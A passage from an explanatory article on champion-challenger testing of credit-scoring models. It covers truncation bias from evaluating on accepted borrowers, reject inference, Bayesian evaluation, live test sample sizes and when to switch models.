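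These results support a modest version of the first position for a bank that only ranks applicants. Such a bank can use out-of-sample tests to discard clearly weaker models, since large gaps in ranking performance often last. It shouldn't use the tests to choose between close rivals or to choose a model for reserves.

### Testing on one later period or several

An out-of-time test on a single period can show that a challenger has already lost its lead, but not that the lead will last. The hypothetical bank's 15,000 loans from early 2024 were all exposed to the same economic conditions, so they are thousands of observations of borrowers but only one observation of how those conditions affect the comparison.

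Adding more loans from the same months does little to reduce uncertainty about the average gap between two models across periods. Suppose the true gap varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the test's sampling error is 0.0075. The combined uncertainty about the average gap is √(0.01² + 0.0075²) = 0.0125. With ten times as many loans from the same period, it falls only to 0.0103. With four periods of the original size, it falls to about 0.006, provided that the periods are independent, which four consecutive quarters of steady growth are not.

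Walk-forward testing uses several periods in order. The developers fit the models to loans whose outcomes were known at some past date, test them on the loans the bank made next, then move the date forward and repeat. They have to respect the delay in outcomes. In July 2023, the hypothetical bank would have known the full 12-month results only for loans made up to June 2022:

| Date of the choice | Loans available for fitting | Loans for testing |
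|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January to June 2022 | July to December 2023 |
| January 2024 | January to December 2022 | January to June 2024 |

At each date, the developers should repeat the whole process of choosing variables, settings and the winning model. If they choose a design using all the data and only refit its weights at each date, information from the later loans will leak into the earlier tests. If they want an untouched final test, they also need to keep the last period out of their decisions, which would leave this bank with just one earlier test to guide those decisions.

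In the PDx experiments on LendingClub loans, the developers retrained XGBoost each month in two ways, adding the newest loans and either keeping all the old ones or dropping an equal span of the oldest. They compared the two versions on the latest loans with known outcomes (the out-of-time test), then measured both on the next month's production loans. The published out-of-time AUCs differed in nine months, by 0.001 to 0.006, and the winner was also ahead in production in all nine. The test periods overlapped, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent successes, but it suggests that recent out-of-time tests can predict near-term performance well.

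The newest version was not always the best. In the last quarter of the small-business experiment, a version of XGBoost retrained on a rolling window had an AUC of 0.905, while the previous quarter's version, which the selection rule had kept as champion, had an AUC of 0.948. A bank that automatically replaces its model after every retraining would have switched to the weaker version.

Even a successful out-of-time test can become outdated quickly. Tan also used data from a 2024 competition run by the consumer lender Home Credit. Adding three extra recurrent features to models built on loans up to week 64 raised their AUC on weeks 65 to 91 by 0.013 to 0.037. The competition then scored the models on hidden loans from later weeks, using a measure that rises with the Gini and falls with instability. With the extra features, the score fell from 0.260 to 0.132 on one part of the hidden data and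 from 0.209 to 0.044 on the other. Within the original test period, most of the improvement in stability had come in the first half.

Breeden and Dobrinov argue that a sound test of a loss model would need several recessions in the fitting data and at least one more in the test data, which no lender has. A bank can partly make up for this by rebuilding both designs on older loans, or on public mortgage data that include 2007 to 2009, and checking whether the challenger still does better. If it can't, its validators can at least state which conditions the test covered. If the challenger does better on loans from early 2024, for example, that is a reason to use it while unemployment and lending policy stay close to what they were then. If either changes sharply, the bank will need to compare the two models again, which it can do much sooner if it has kept scoring new borrowers with both.

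## How testing on accepted borrowers favours the challenger

Every test described so far, including the out-of-time test, uses only loans that the bank made. The bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. If it used the champion to decide whom to decline, comparing the two models on the accepted borrowers usually understates the champion's performance relative to the challenger's. This is a form of selection bias, often called truncation bias because the cutoff removes one end of the champion's score range.

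The unseen group of rejected applicants can be much larger than the group of accepted borrowers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports 53,367 loans that LendingClub issued in 2012, against 337,277 applications that it rejected.

### How the cutoff distorts the comparison

The bias arises in three steps:

1. The champion scores every applicant, and the bank declines everyone below its cutoff.
2. The bank observes repayment only among the people it approved, so its test sample contains no low champion scores.
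3. The sample still contains some low challenger scores, because the two models disagree about some applicants.

Because the test covers only borrowers the champion accepted, it leaves out the champion's clearest successes, the declined applicants who would have defaulted. It also leaves out the challenger's worst mistakes, the risky applicants it would have approved but the champion declined. The test does include all the defaulters the champion approved, which are the champion's worst mistakes.

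Suppose ten people apply for a loan, and a higher score means a safer borrower. The bank approves anyone with a champion score above 3.

| Applicant | Outcome if given a loan | Champion's score | Challenger's score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Default | 1 | 3 | Decline |
| B | Default | 2 | 7 | Decline |
| C | Default | 3 | 1 | Decline |
| D | Repay | 4 | 5 | Approve |
| E | Repay | 5 | 4 | Approve |
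| F | Repay | 6 | 8 | Approve |
| G | Default | 7 | 2 | Approve |
| H | Repay | 8 | 6 | Approve |
| I | Repay | 9 | 10 | Approve |
| J | Repay | 10 | 9 | Approve |

Among all ten applicants, each model ranks 21 of the 24 pairs of defaulters and non-defaulters correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. The champion misranks G and the challenger misranks B. But the bank declined B, so it sees only the champion's mistake. Among the seven approved applicants, the champion has an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the challenger has a perfect 1. If the bank had used the challenger to approve applicants, the two AUCs would be reversed.

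### How large the bias can be

Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, showed the same effect with two scores that are equally good by construction. Both scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for defaulters and μ for non-defaulters, and within each group the two scores have a correlation of ρ. The bank approves applicants whose champion score exceeds t. Among the approved defaulters, the scores then have these densities:

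champion: φ(s) / Φ(−t) for s above t, and 0 below it

challenger: φ(s) × Φ((ρ × s − t) / √(1 − ρ²)) / Φ(−t)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a value. The extra factor in the second formula is the chance that a defaulter with a challenger score of s also passed the champion's cutoff. At a correlation of 1, the cutoff affects both scores in the same way, so there is no bias. At a correlation of 0, the chance of passing the cutoff is the same for every s, so the challenger's AUC does not change while the champion's falls.

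Hand and Adams found that the AUC, KS and H-measure all falsely favoured the challenger. The bias grew as the cutoff rose, because a stricter cutoff removes more of the champion's range of scores. It also grew as the correlation between the two models' scores fell, because the cutoff then removed fewer of the challenger's low scores.

The sizes they report are less useful. When μ is 2.2, they list an AUC of 0.76 among all applicants, but their formulas give 0.94. The table below instead applies the formulas to two scores with a true AUC of 0.75, assuming that 10 percent of applicants would default.

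| Share of applicants approved | Champion's AUC | Challenger's AUC, correlation 0.8 | Challenger's AUC, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 80% | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.704 |
| 64% | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| 45% | 0.630 | 0.648 | 0.682 |

At the hypothetical bank, a lead of about 0.014 on the 15,000 loans from early 2024 would be hard to attribute to chance. But truncation alone would produce a lead of 0.026 if the bank approved 80 percent of applicants and the two scores had a correlation of 0.5. Testing on more loans would only measure this false lead more precisely, and testing on later loans would not remove it if those borrowers also had to pass the champion's cutoff.

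The test results of the most innovative challengers are therefore the most suspect. A retrained version of the champion usually correlates highly with it and gains little from truncation. A model built on new data, such as bank statements, may have a low correlation with the champion because it contains valuable information or because it is noisy, and the test favours it in both cases.

Testing on approved borrowers can also favour the champion, because it leaves out the applicants the champion wrongly rejected. A champion that ranks applicants accurately above its cutoff but poorly below it will look better than it should. Hand and Adams's result applies to scores with similar distributions, so it gives strong reason to expect a bias towards the challenger but does not guarantee one.

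### A UK bank's loans

Hand and Adams also tried the comparison on about 42,000 cases from a major UK bank, dating from 1994 to 1997. They put the cases in random order so changes in borrowers over time would not affect the result. They fitted two logistic regressions to 20,000 cases, an "old" model with 6 variables and a "new" one with 15. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.37.

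The old model performed slightly better across all 22,000 remaining cases. Hand and Adams then kept only the 80 percent that the old model scored as safest, as if the bank had used that model to approve applicants.

| Test sample | Old model's AUC | New model's AUC | Difference (new − old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test cases | 0.681 | 0.676 | −0.005 |
| Safest 80 percent by the old model | 0.633 | 0.661 | +0.028 |

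The old model's lead of 0.005 is small, and without a margin of error it could be due to chance. The shift of 0.033 between the two samples matters more. A bank that saw only the second row would probably have replaced a model that was at least about as good as the new one. Hand and Adams describe the example as an illustration rather than a realistic scorecard project, and both models had the benefit of being fitted to data that no cutoff had truncated.

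A bank can repeat this exercise on its own loans at almost no cost. It drops the approved borrowers with the lowest champion scores, first the bottom 10 percent and then the bottom 20 percent, and compares the models after each cut. If the challenger's lead grows quickly, the original cutoff has probably inflated it too. The exercise shows whether the bank has a reason to spend money measuring the lead among all applicants, which the exercise itself can't measure.

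Evidence suggests that the problem also affects choices among challengers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) ranked 28 versions of one method by their AUC on accepted borrowers and again by their AUC on an unbiased sample, and found very little correlation between the two rankings. A measure called kickout, which gives a revised model a higher score for rejecting previously accepted customers who defaulted, had a stronger correlation with the results on the unbiased sample, at 0.41. The 28 versions differed only in their settings, so some of the disagreement may be noise among models that perform almost equally well.

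### Approving a random sample below the cutoff

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants whom the champion would decline, and wait for the outcomes. Suppose a bank approves 30,000 applicants in a year and would normally decline another 10,000, but approves 1,000 of those at random. In the comparison, each of these 1,000 borrowers counts ten times, because each represents ten applicants below the cutoff.

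The method needs no assumption about how declined applicants behave, but the bank must stick to the random choice. If loan officers pick the 1,000 who seem most promising, the sample will again be too safe.

If 15 percent of the 1,000 borrowers below the cutoff default and the bank loses $6,000 on each default, it loses $900,000, less the interest it earns from the other 850. About 150 people also end up with a default on their record that they would have avoided if the bank had refused them. The results are also less precise than you would expect from the number of loans. If 4 percent of the 30,000 ordinary borrowers default, they supply 1,200 defaults, while the 150 defaults below the cutoff are weighted to count as 1,500, so those 150 people make up more than half the total weight among defaulters.

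A bank can reduce the cost by sampling only the declined applicants whom the challenger would approve, since switching models would change the decision only for them and for those whom only the champion approves. In the ten-applicant example, the bank would lend to B. This shows whether the additional applicants the challenger approves would repay, but it doesn't give either model's AUC among all applicants.

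Random approval is most practical for small loans. Monedo, which made microloans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66 percent of those borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those it approved in the usual way. A default rate near 66 percent would be ruinous with mortgages.

### Using loans that declined applicants got elsewhere

Some applicants borrow from another lender soon after a bank declines them. A credit bureau can supply their repayment records, which the bank can use as a proxy for how its own loan would have performed. This costs the bank far less than making the loans itself.

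The proxy works only if the two loans are similar enough. A borrower who defaults on a $2,000 loan at 30 percent interest might have repaid $10,000 at 12 percent, or the reverse. The proxy also leaves out declined applicants who found no credit anywhere. They are probably riskier than the applicants the other lender approved, because that lender also chose its borrowers, perhaps with information the first bank did not have.

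In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia assessed this practice with a nationally representative sample of US credit bureau records. Ignoring rejected applicants made the models' forecasts significantly less accurate but had little effect on how well the models separated good borrowers from bad. They also found that validating scores only on accepted applicants can be misleading. A scorecard built on approved borrowers may therefore rank all applicants quite well, even though a test on approved borrowers misstates how well it ranks them.

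### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating how declined applicants would have performed and adding them to the data. Lenders mainly use it to build models, but they can also use it to add declined applicants to a test sample. Simple versions label as defaulters either all declined applicants or only those whose estimated PD exceeds a limit. Parcelling divides declined applicants into score bands and assigns defaults in each band at an assumed rate, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers with the same scores.

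All these methods need information that the approved loans do not contain. If a bank's decisions depended only on facts in its records, the bank can assume that approved and declined applicants with the same facts carry the same risk. Even then, it has to extrapolate to applicants with scores so low that none were approved. The assumption fails if staff used other information. For example, a loan officer may have declined someone with a good score because of a court judgment that is missing from the model's data.

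*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a 2013 attempt at reject inference by Bücker and colleagues, using a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, 4,000 approvals and only 169 defaults. It concludes that the data do not identify the difference the method is supposed to correct. Two analysts could fit the approved loans equally well and still reach different conclusions about the declined applicants.

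In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on loans that Monedo had approved at random. They trained boosted-tree models on 39,579 accepted applications, with and without inferred outcomes for 18,047 rejected ones, and measured each model's AUC on the random sample.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC on the random sample |
|---|---|
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 |
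| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 |

The last method, which the paper introduces, discards the rejected applicants who are most and least like accepted ones, uses a logistic regression to label only the clearest of the remaining cases, and fits the boosted trees to the enlarged sample. It did best on every measure, but the gain over ignoring rejected applicants was only 0.018, and some standard methods did worse than ignoring them.

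### Bayesian evaluation

Kozodoi and colleagues found a much larger benefit from correcting the test than from correcting the model. Their Bayesian evaluation works as follows:

1. Give each rejected applicant an estimated PD, using the original score or the bank's current scorecard.
2. Draw a random outcome for each of them. An applicant with a PD of 30 percent becomes a defaulter in about 30 percent of draws.
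3. Combine these invented outcomes with the real outcomes of accepted borrowers, and calculate the AUC or any other measure for the model under test.
4. Repeat the draws until the average result settles down.

They used several methods to predict how a model would perform on the randomly approved loans, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method. The last column is the default rate among applicants the model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent.

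| Method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on accepted borrowers only | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweight accepted borrowers to resemble all applicants | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Reweighting barely helped. It gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones, so it can't represent a kind of applicant the lender never accepted.

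In simulations, a test on accepted applicants predicted a default rate of about 1 percent for a model whose true rate was 21 percent. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the typical error. It still worked better than ignoring rejected applicants when the researchers added large errors to the estimated default probabilities, and when they let decisions depend on a factor missing from the model, though it was less accurate in the second case. They also estimated that a lender using Bayesian evaluation to set its approval rate could raise its return per dollar lent by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points. That estimate relies on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, and concerns how many people to approve rather than which model to use.

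These results are strong evidence that the method can predict how one model will perform. Comparing a champion with a challenger is harder, because the bank has to choose which model's PDs to use for the invented outcomes. Suppose the champion gives 1,000 declined applicants a PD of 30 percent, the challenger gives them 10 percent, and the true rate is 12 percent. If the bank draws outcomes from the champion's PDs, about 300 of the 1,000 will be counted as defaults. The challenger will look badly wrong even though its PD is closer to the true rate, so the test will be biased towards the champion instead of the challenger.

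A fairer approach is to draw the outcomes from a third model, or to run the comparison once with each model's PDs. If the challenger wins even when the outcomes come from the champion's PDs, truncation probably doesn't explain its lead. If the winner changes, the data can't show which model is better, and the bank needs some real outcomes from below the cutoff.

Bayesian evaluation and reject inference also depend on keeping declined applicants' data in the same form as borrowers' data. But in LendingClub's public files, the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the person asked for, while the amount for an issued loan can be a smaller sum that the company agreed to lend. A model might then appear to distinguish good applicants from bad when it is only distinguishing one file from the other. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping more data on people who never became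 customers also raises privacy concerns.

### A dispute between two sellers of credit scores

FICO has a commercial reason to stress truncation bias, since its scores are often the ones a challenger would replace. FICO's *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* recommends random approvals, reject inference and, as a cheaper option, applying an equally strict cutoff to the challenger. If the champion's cutoff excluded 30 percent of applicants, the bank also removes those in the challenger's bottom 30 percent. This treats the models alike but discards the applicants whom one model would accept and the other would reject. In the ten-applicant example it removes G, leaving six borrowers who all repaid and no way to compare the models.

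FICO's main target is VantageScore, a rival owned by the three large US credit bureaus. The dispute is over mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. For these loans, lenders long relied on an older FICO score, Classic FICO, and generally required at least 620. In a 2025 white paper, FICO compared Classic FICO with its newer FICO Score 10 T on mortgages from 2016 and 2017. When it reweighted the sample to match the scores of Fannie Mae's borrowers, almost none of whom were below 620, Classic FICO's KS fell from 52.0 to 44.3 and the newer score's fell from 57.0 to 52.7. The newer score's lead grew from 5.0 points to 8.3.

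Hand and Adams predict this pattern. FICO goes further and argues that VantageScore might trail Classic FICO on a full sample, but it had no VantageScore data to test this. FICO also advertises the larger lead, 8.3 points, as the improvement from its own new score.

VantageScore (2025) accepts that the public data include only loans that FICO scores allowed, but says, without offering a calculation, that this gives an advantage only to Classic FICO. The data do leave out people whom VantageScore would have approved and who would have repaid, so the test doesn't measure its ability to find them. But the data also leave out people it would have approved who would have defaulted, and Hand and Adams's analysis suggests that the net effect usually favours the challenger.

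VantageScore reported a 48.5 percent advantage in predicting defaults on 2019 mortgages, but it truncated the sample a second time by using only borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. This left Classic FICO a range of 620 to 720 and VantageScore a range of 383 to 850, according to National Mortgage Professional's *‘Great Credit Score War’ Heats Up* (2025). When the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, used all 2019 loans and combined the bureaus' scores in the same way for both models, Classic FICO performed slightly better. VantageScore defends its choice as a stress test of vulnerable borrowers and points out that FICO has sponsored AEI events. But a tester can select vulnerable borrowers by something other than either score, such as a small down payment, without handicapping one of the models so directly.

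Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released data with all three scores in July 2026. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public. Here's What It Shows About Credit Score Modernization* describes a study that FICO commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman, which found FICO Score 10 T ahead of VantageScore 4.0 in every year of lending. Both are challengers here, because lenders had used Classic FICO to screen the borrowers. Truncation would still help whichever challenger is less correlated with Classic FICO. If that is VantageScore, as FICO believes, truncation can't explain Score 10 T's lead.

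### When the bias is small

Truncation matters little if the bank approves nearly everyone, or if the challenger's scores closely follow the champion's. It also matters less if the champion had little influence on past approvals, for instance because loan officers decided, although their judgment then creates a separate selection problem. A bank that plans to keep the champion's cutoff and use the challenger only to price loans above it can test both models on approved borrowers, since those are the borrowers whose loans it will price.

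The bias is usually negligible for models that score existing accounts. A bank rescoring its credit-card customers each month sees what happens to the low scorers as well as the high ones, because a low behaviour score rarely closes an account. The customers all passed an application score, but the new model will only score people who did. The exception is a bank that acts strongly on the champion's scores. If it cuts the limits of low scorers and some of them avoid default as a result, the champion will seem to have overstated their risk, and a challenger that rated them as safe will look more accurate than it is.

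## Testing a challenger on live loans and deciding whether to switch

A bank can test a challenger on new applicants in two ways. In parallel scoring, the bank records the challenger's score for every applicant but uses only the champion's score to decide. In a random-assignment test, the bank uses the challenger's score to decide for a randomly chosen share of applicants.

### Scoring in parallel

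Parallel scoring adds no lending risk, because the champion still decides every application. It is mainly a test of the software. Developers build models in a research system, and the production system may supply the same information in a different form, such as recording a missing income as zero where the development sample left it blank. The bank can find such errors within weeks by rescoring the same applicants in the research system and comparing the results. It also learns how many applicants the challenger would approve, and how often the challenger can't produce a score because a data supplier is offline.

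After 12 months the bank can also compare the two models on defaults. But it has outcomes only for borrowers the champion approved, so truncation bias affects this comparison just as it affects a test on old loans.

### Letting the challenger decide for some applicants

Random assignment gives the bank real outcomes for people the champion would have declined. It also measures how applicants respond to the challenger's decisions, such as how many leave for better offers elsewhere when it raises their interest rate. A model's scores alone can't show this.

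The bank should assign each applicant to a model before either model scores them, and base the assignment on something permanent, such as the customer number. Otherwise someone declined on Monday could reapply on Tuesday and get the other model. If a loan officer overrides a decision, the applicant still counts in the original group, because removing overrides would make the two groups no longer comparable.

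The bank should measure results per applicant as well as per loan. A challenger can cut the default rate simply by approving fewer people, and the bank might then lose more in interest than it saves on defaults.

Both groups apply in the same months, so a change in the economy affects both. This makes random assignment much more reliable than comparing results before and after a switch. The test still covers only one period, and the challenger's lead may not last into the next.

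### The swap set

The swap set consists of the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Suppose 20,000 people apply and each model would approve 15,000 of them.

| Group | Applicants | Defaults if approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 14,000 | 360 | 2.6% |
| Only the champion approves (swap-outs) | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Only the challenger approves (swap-ins) | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
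| Both models decline | 4,000 | Not known | Not known |

The bank has 450 defaults with the champion, or 3.0 percent of its loans, and 405 with the challenger, or 2.7 percent. The difference of 45 comes entirely from the 2,000 people in the swap set, because the other 18,000 get the same decision from either model. If the bank also uses scores to set prices or credit limits, anyone who would get different terms belongs in the swap set too.

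Parallel scoring shows the size of the swap set and the default rate of the swap-outs, since the champion approved them. A 9 percent default rate shows that the challenger identifies risky borrowers that the champion approved. But the swap-ins might default at 10 percent, so the bank has to lend to some of them to find out whether switching would be profitable.

### How many loans a live test needs

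A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. To compare default rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 3.0 and 2.7 percent, n is about 48,000 loans per group. The hypothetical bank makes 2,500 loans a month, so it would need more than three years to fill both groups, then another year for the last loans to complete the 12-month default window.

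| Challenger's default rate (champion's is 3.0%) | Loans in each group | Months to make the loans | Months including the default window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.85% | 198,000 | 158 | 170 |
| 2.7% | 48,000 | 39 | 51 |
| 2.4% | 11,500 | 9 | 21 |
| 2.0% | 3,800 | 3 | 15 |

These figures assume an even split. A cautious bank might let the challenger decide for only 10 percent of applicants, but the test would then need about 257,000 loans in total instead of 97,000. The smaller share would limit the bank's losses from a bad challenger, but a bad champion would stay in use for several more years.

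The bank can shorten the test greatly by having both models score every applicant, then comparing only the swap-ins approved by the challenger with the swap-outs approved by the champion. Most of the loans in each group went to people both models would approve, and these loans add random variation but no information about which model to choose. To tell 9 percent from 4.5 percent, the bank needs only about 480 borrowers of each kind. At 3,333 applications a month, split evenly, it would find them in about six months and have full results in 18.

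The saving depends on how often the models disagree. If the swap set were twice as large and the challenger still prevented only 45 defaults, the bank might be comparing default rates of 7 percent and 4.75 percent. It would then need about 1,700 borrowers in each group and ten months to find them. The bank also has to allow for the size of the two groups, and should compare profits as well as default rates if the challenger approves more people than it turns away.

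### Early delinquency and early stopping

Banks often want an answer before the default window ends, so they look at early delinquency, such as falling 30 days behind in the first six months. Early delinquency is more common than default and appears sooner. If the early delinquency rate is 6 percent for the champion and 5.4 percent for the challenger, a full comparison needs about 23,000 loans in each group and takes 25 months instead of 51.

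Early delinquency can mislead the bank because missed early payments and defaults can have different causes. Suppose 3,000 borrowers miss early payments and 900 of them later default. A challenger that declines 300 of those who would have caught up cuts early delinquency by 10 percent without preventing any defaults. The bank can check older loan vintages to see whether the model that did better on early payments also did better on defaults. Even so, low early delinquency is a weaker reason to promote a challenger than high early delinquency is to stop one.

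Testing the results repeatedly as they come in also raises the chance of a false positive. If the models are equally good and the bank runs a 5 percent significance test after each tenth of the data, it has about a 19 percent chance of finding a significant difference at least once. Managers who stop as soon as the challenger looks better will therefore approve too many challengers that aren't better, and will overestimate the gain from those that are.

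The simplest protection is to set the end date in advance and wait. If the bank wants to be able to stop early, it can require stronger evidence at first. Under a rule that O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979 for medical trials, a test with five equally spaced looks at the results needs a lead of about 4.6 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. The bank can set a looser limit for stopping because of losses, since abandoning a good challenger usually costs less than continuing to approve bad loans.

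### When more evidence is worth waiting for

Waiting has a cost if the challenger is better, because the bank keeps lending with the weaker model. *The Challenger*, a paper that Digalakis, Pérignon, Saurin and Sentenac first posted in December 2025, treats this as an investment decision. A lender gains access to a new kind of data, but its old loans lack it. The challenger therefore has to learn from a small, growing set of new loans, while the champion has already learned from a large one. At each review the lender retrains the challenger and makes one of three choices:

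- Switch to the challenger.
- Discard it permanently and stop buying the new data.
- Continue collecting data and decide later.

The challenger's advantage follows a learning curve. With N loans to learn from, its average gain per loan over the champion is

G = g* − g₀ / N^α

Here g* is the gain it would eventually reach, g₀ determines how far behind it starts, and α determines how quickly it catches up. Let n be the number of loans each month, T the number of months over which the lender can benefit, c the cost of the new data per loan, and S the one-time cost of switching. Switching after t months is worth

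n × (T − t) × G(t) − c × n × T − S

A longer wait raises G but leaves fewer months to earn it. Suppose the hypothetical bank has 2,500 loans a month and a five-year horizon, with g* at $30, g₀ at $3,000 and α at 0.5. After one month the challenger loses $30 per loan compared with the champion, and after four months the two perform equally. The best time to switch is month 18, when the challenger gains about $16 per loan, or $1,665,000 over the remaining 42 months. If the bank waits until month 36, the gain per loan rises to $20, but the total falls to $1,200,000.

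In this version of the model, the costs determine whether to switch but not when. If the data cost $5 per loan and switching costs $500,000, the bank gains $415,000 by switching in month 18. If the data cost $8 per loan, it would lose $35,000 and should not have started the test. But a bank that has already reached month 18 can't recover what it spent, and it is still $325,000 better off switching than discarding the challenger.

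When the horizon is long, the best time to switch is approximately

t = [α × g₀ × T / (g* × n^α)]^(1 / (1 + α))

For the example, this gives about 15 months, which is reasonably close to the exact answer. A model that learns more slowly justifies a longer wait. Costs also affect the timing when the data cost more after the switch than before it, or when the lender discounts future profits.

### Three rules for a lender that can't see the future

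No lender knows its challenger's learning curve in advance. Digalakis and colleagues compared three kinds of rule that use only the results so far.

With a one-shot rule, the lender picks a date, evaluates the challenger once, and then either switches to it or discards it. With a greedy rule, the lender evaluates the challenger repeatedly, each time putting a margin of error around the current estimate of the gain. It switches if even the low estimate makes the investment profitable, stops testing if even the high estimate makes it unprofitable, and otherwise keeps testing. After stopping, the lender still switches if that is better than discarding the challenger, ignoring costs already incurred.

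A look-ahead rule also considers how fast the challenger is improving. The lender fits a straight line to the challenger's recent results, extends it forward, and continues the test if switching later looks more valuable than the best choice today. In one version, the lender makes the slope steeper to allow for measurement error, so that a single poor result doesn't end the test.

The paper proves that a lender can do nearly as well as it would with perfect foresight, without knowing the whole learning curve. If it stops testing after a time roughly proportional to T^(2/3), where T is the horizon, and then chooses reliably, its average monthly shortfall shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The one-shot rule can meet these conditions, and so can the look-ahead rule with the allowance for error. The greedy rule may not, because it can stop too early. The proof doesn't give the stopping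 date, because the constant that multiplies T^(2/3) depends on the case.

### Results on LendingClub loans

The researchers tested the rules on 705,302 LendingClub loans made from May 2014 to April 2017, of which about 21 percent defaulted. They fitted the champion to 189,250 loans from 2014 and 2015, using seven traditional variables. The challenger had 22 more variables and could use loans from 2016 onwards. They reviewed it eight times, roughly doubling the number of loans each time, from 500 to 127,500, to limit retraining. At each review they fitted the challenger to half the loans and tested it on the other half. They repeated the exercise on 30 different samples.

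They measured the gain as the difference in AUC and expressed costs in the same unit. New data cost 0.0025 per loan, and switching was free. In one scenario, the challenger was a logistic regression with high training costs, and both the model and its costs favoured an early switch. In the other, the challenger was LightGBM, a form of gradient-boosted trees, with low training costs.

| Rule | Logistic regression, best switch around review 4 (7,500 loans) | LightGBM, best switch around review 6 (31,500 loans) |
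|---|---|---|
| One-shot at review 4 | Good | Much worse, because it was too early |
| One-shot at the first or last review | Unprofitable | Unprofitable |
| Greedy | Erratic, with some early discards | Erratic, with some early discards |
| Look-ahead | Erratic, often too late | Close to the best possible |
| Look-ahead with allowance for error | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |

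The greedy rule failed because the first three reviews were very noisy. A good challenger could look bad with so few loans, and the rule sometimes discarded it before it had time to improve. When a further experiment halved the data, the greedy rule became largely unprofitable for logistic regression, while the look-ahead rules still made money.

The best rule, the look-ahead rule with the allowance for error, could also lose money. When the researchers made the data ten times as expensive, even a perfectly timed switch to the logistic regression barely broke even. The rule switched slightly late and incurred retraining costs along the way, so it ended with a loss. When the challenger was LightGBM, the rule correctly discarded it every time.

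Logistic regression earned more than LightGBM under most of the rules, even though its training costs were higher. It improved faster and performed better at every review, though the two were close by the end. A bank that compared only final AUCs would have missed most of this difference.

The comparison probably favors the winning rule somewhat. The researchers picked the fourth review for the one-shot rule because the rule did best there in the first scenario, and they tuned the two rules with error margins on these loans. But the look-ahead rule's results changed little with its settings, while no single setting of the greedy rule worked well throughout. A lender therefore risks less by choosing poor settings for the look-ahead rule.

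### What the switching study leaves out

The most important omission is that the champion can decay. The theory gives it a fixed expected performance, and the researchers never retrained it in the experiments. In practice, its predictions may get worse while the bank is still testing the challenger. Suppose the hypothetical bank's champion starts losing an extra $10 per loan in month 6 and the challenger is unaffected. The best time to switch then moves from month 18 to month 15, and the data at $8 per loan become well worth buying. A bank that had permanently discarded the challenger would have lost its best replacement. If retraining could restore the champion, however, the extra $10 loss would be a reason to retrain it first.

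The researchers also removed the loans most likely to reveal such problems. They left out 2018 to 2020, when LendingClub's applications fell sharply and default rates were unstable, and parts of 2014 and 2017 with unusual default rates. The remaining data shifted slightly over time, and the ranking of the rules was similar when the researchers shuffled the dates, but this is little evidence of how the rules would rank in a recession. They also dropped the interest rate, home ownership and job title, partly to widen the gap between the models and make the rules' behaviour clearer.

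The experiments treat each loan's outcome as known when its batch arrives, although the loans lasted three or five years. A bank with a 12-month default window would have to wait a year to learn anything from its first 500 loans. Early reviews would be less useful, and a large part of the horizon would pass before the first decision. The rules are therefore more useful for deciding how often to review a challenger than for setting the date of a switch.

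### Whether the gain covers the cost

After a live test, the bank can compare the challenger's estimated benefit with the full cost of switching. At the hypothetical bank, cutting the default rate from 3.0 to 2.7 percent prevents 90 defaults a year. At $6,000 each, that saves $540,000. Suppose validation, new software and staff training cost $1.2 million, and the challenger costs $100,000 a year more to run. With net savings of $440,000 a year, the bank would recover the $1.2 million in about 2.7 years, roughly as long as it might keep the model before replacing it.

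The estimate is very uncertain. With 48,000 loans in each group, the 95 percent interval for a measured gain of 0.3 percentage points runs from about 0.09 to 0.51. The annual saving could therefore range from about $160,000 to $920,000, and the payback period from 1.5 to 19 years, so switching could be a poor investment even though the gain is statistically significant.

Replacing the champion often costs more than managers expect because other systems use its score. Price tables, credit limits and reserves may depend on it. If a score of 640 meant a probability of default (PD) of 4 percent under the champion but means 6 percent under the challenger, every rule that uses 640 has to change. Rescaling the challenger so that each score keeps its old PD avoids much of this work, but staff still have to check the rules that combine the score with other facts, because those rules may now select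 different people.

### Reasons for declined applicants

Regulation B also requires US lenders that decline an applicant to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, amended it in 2026, but the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of adverse action, such as a refusal, among the subjects it covers.

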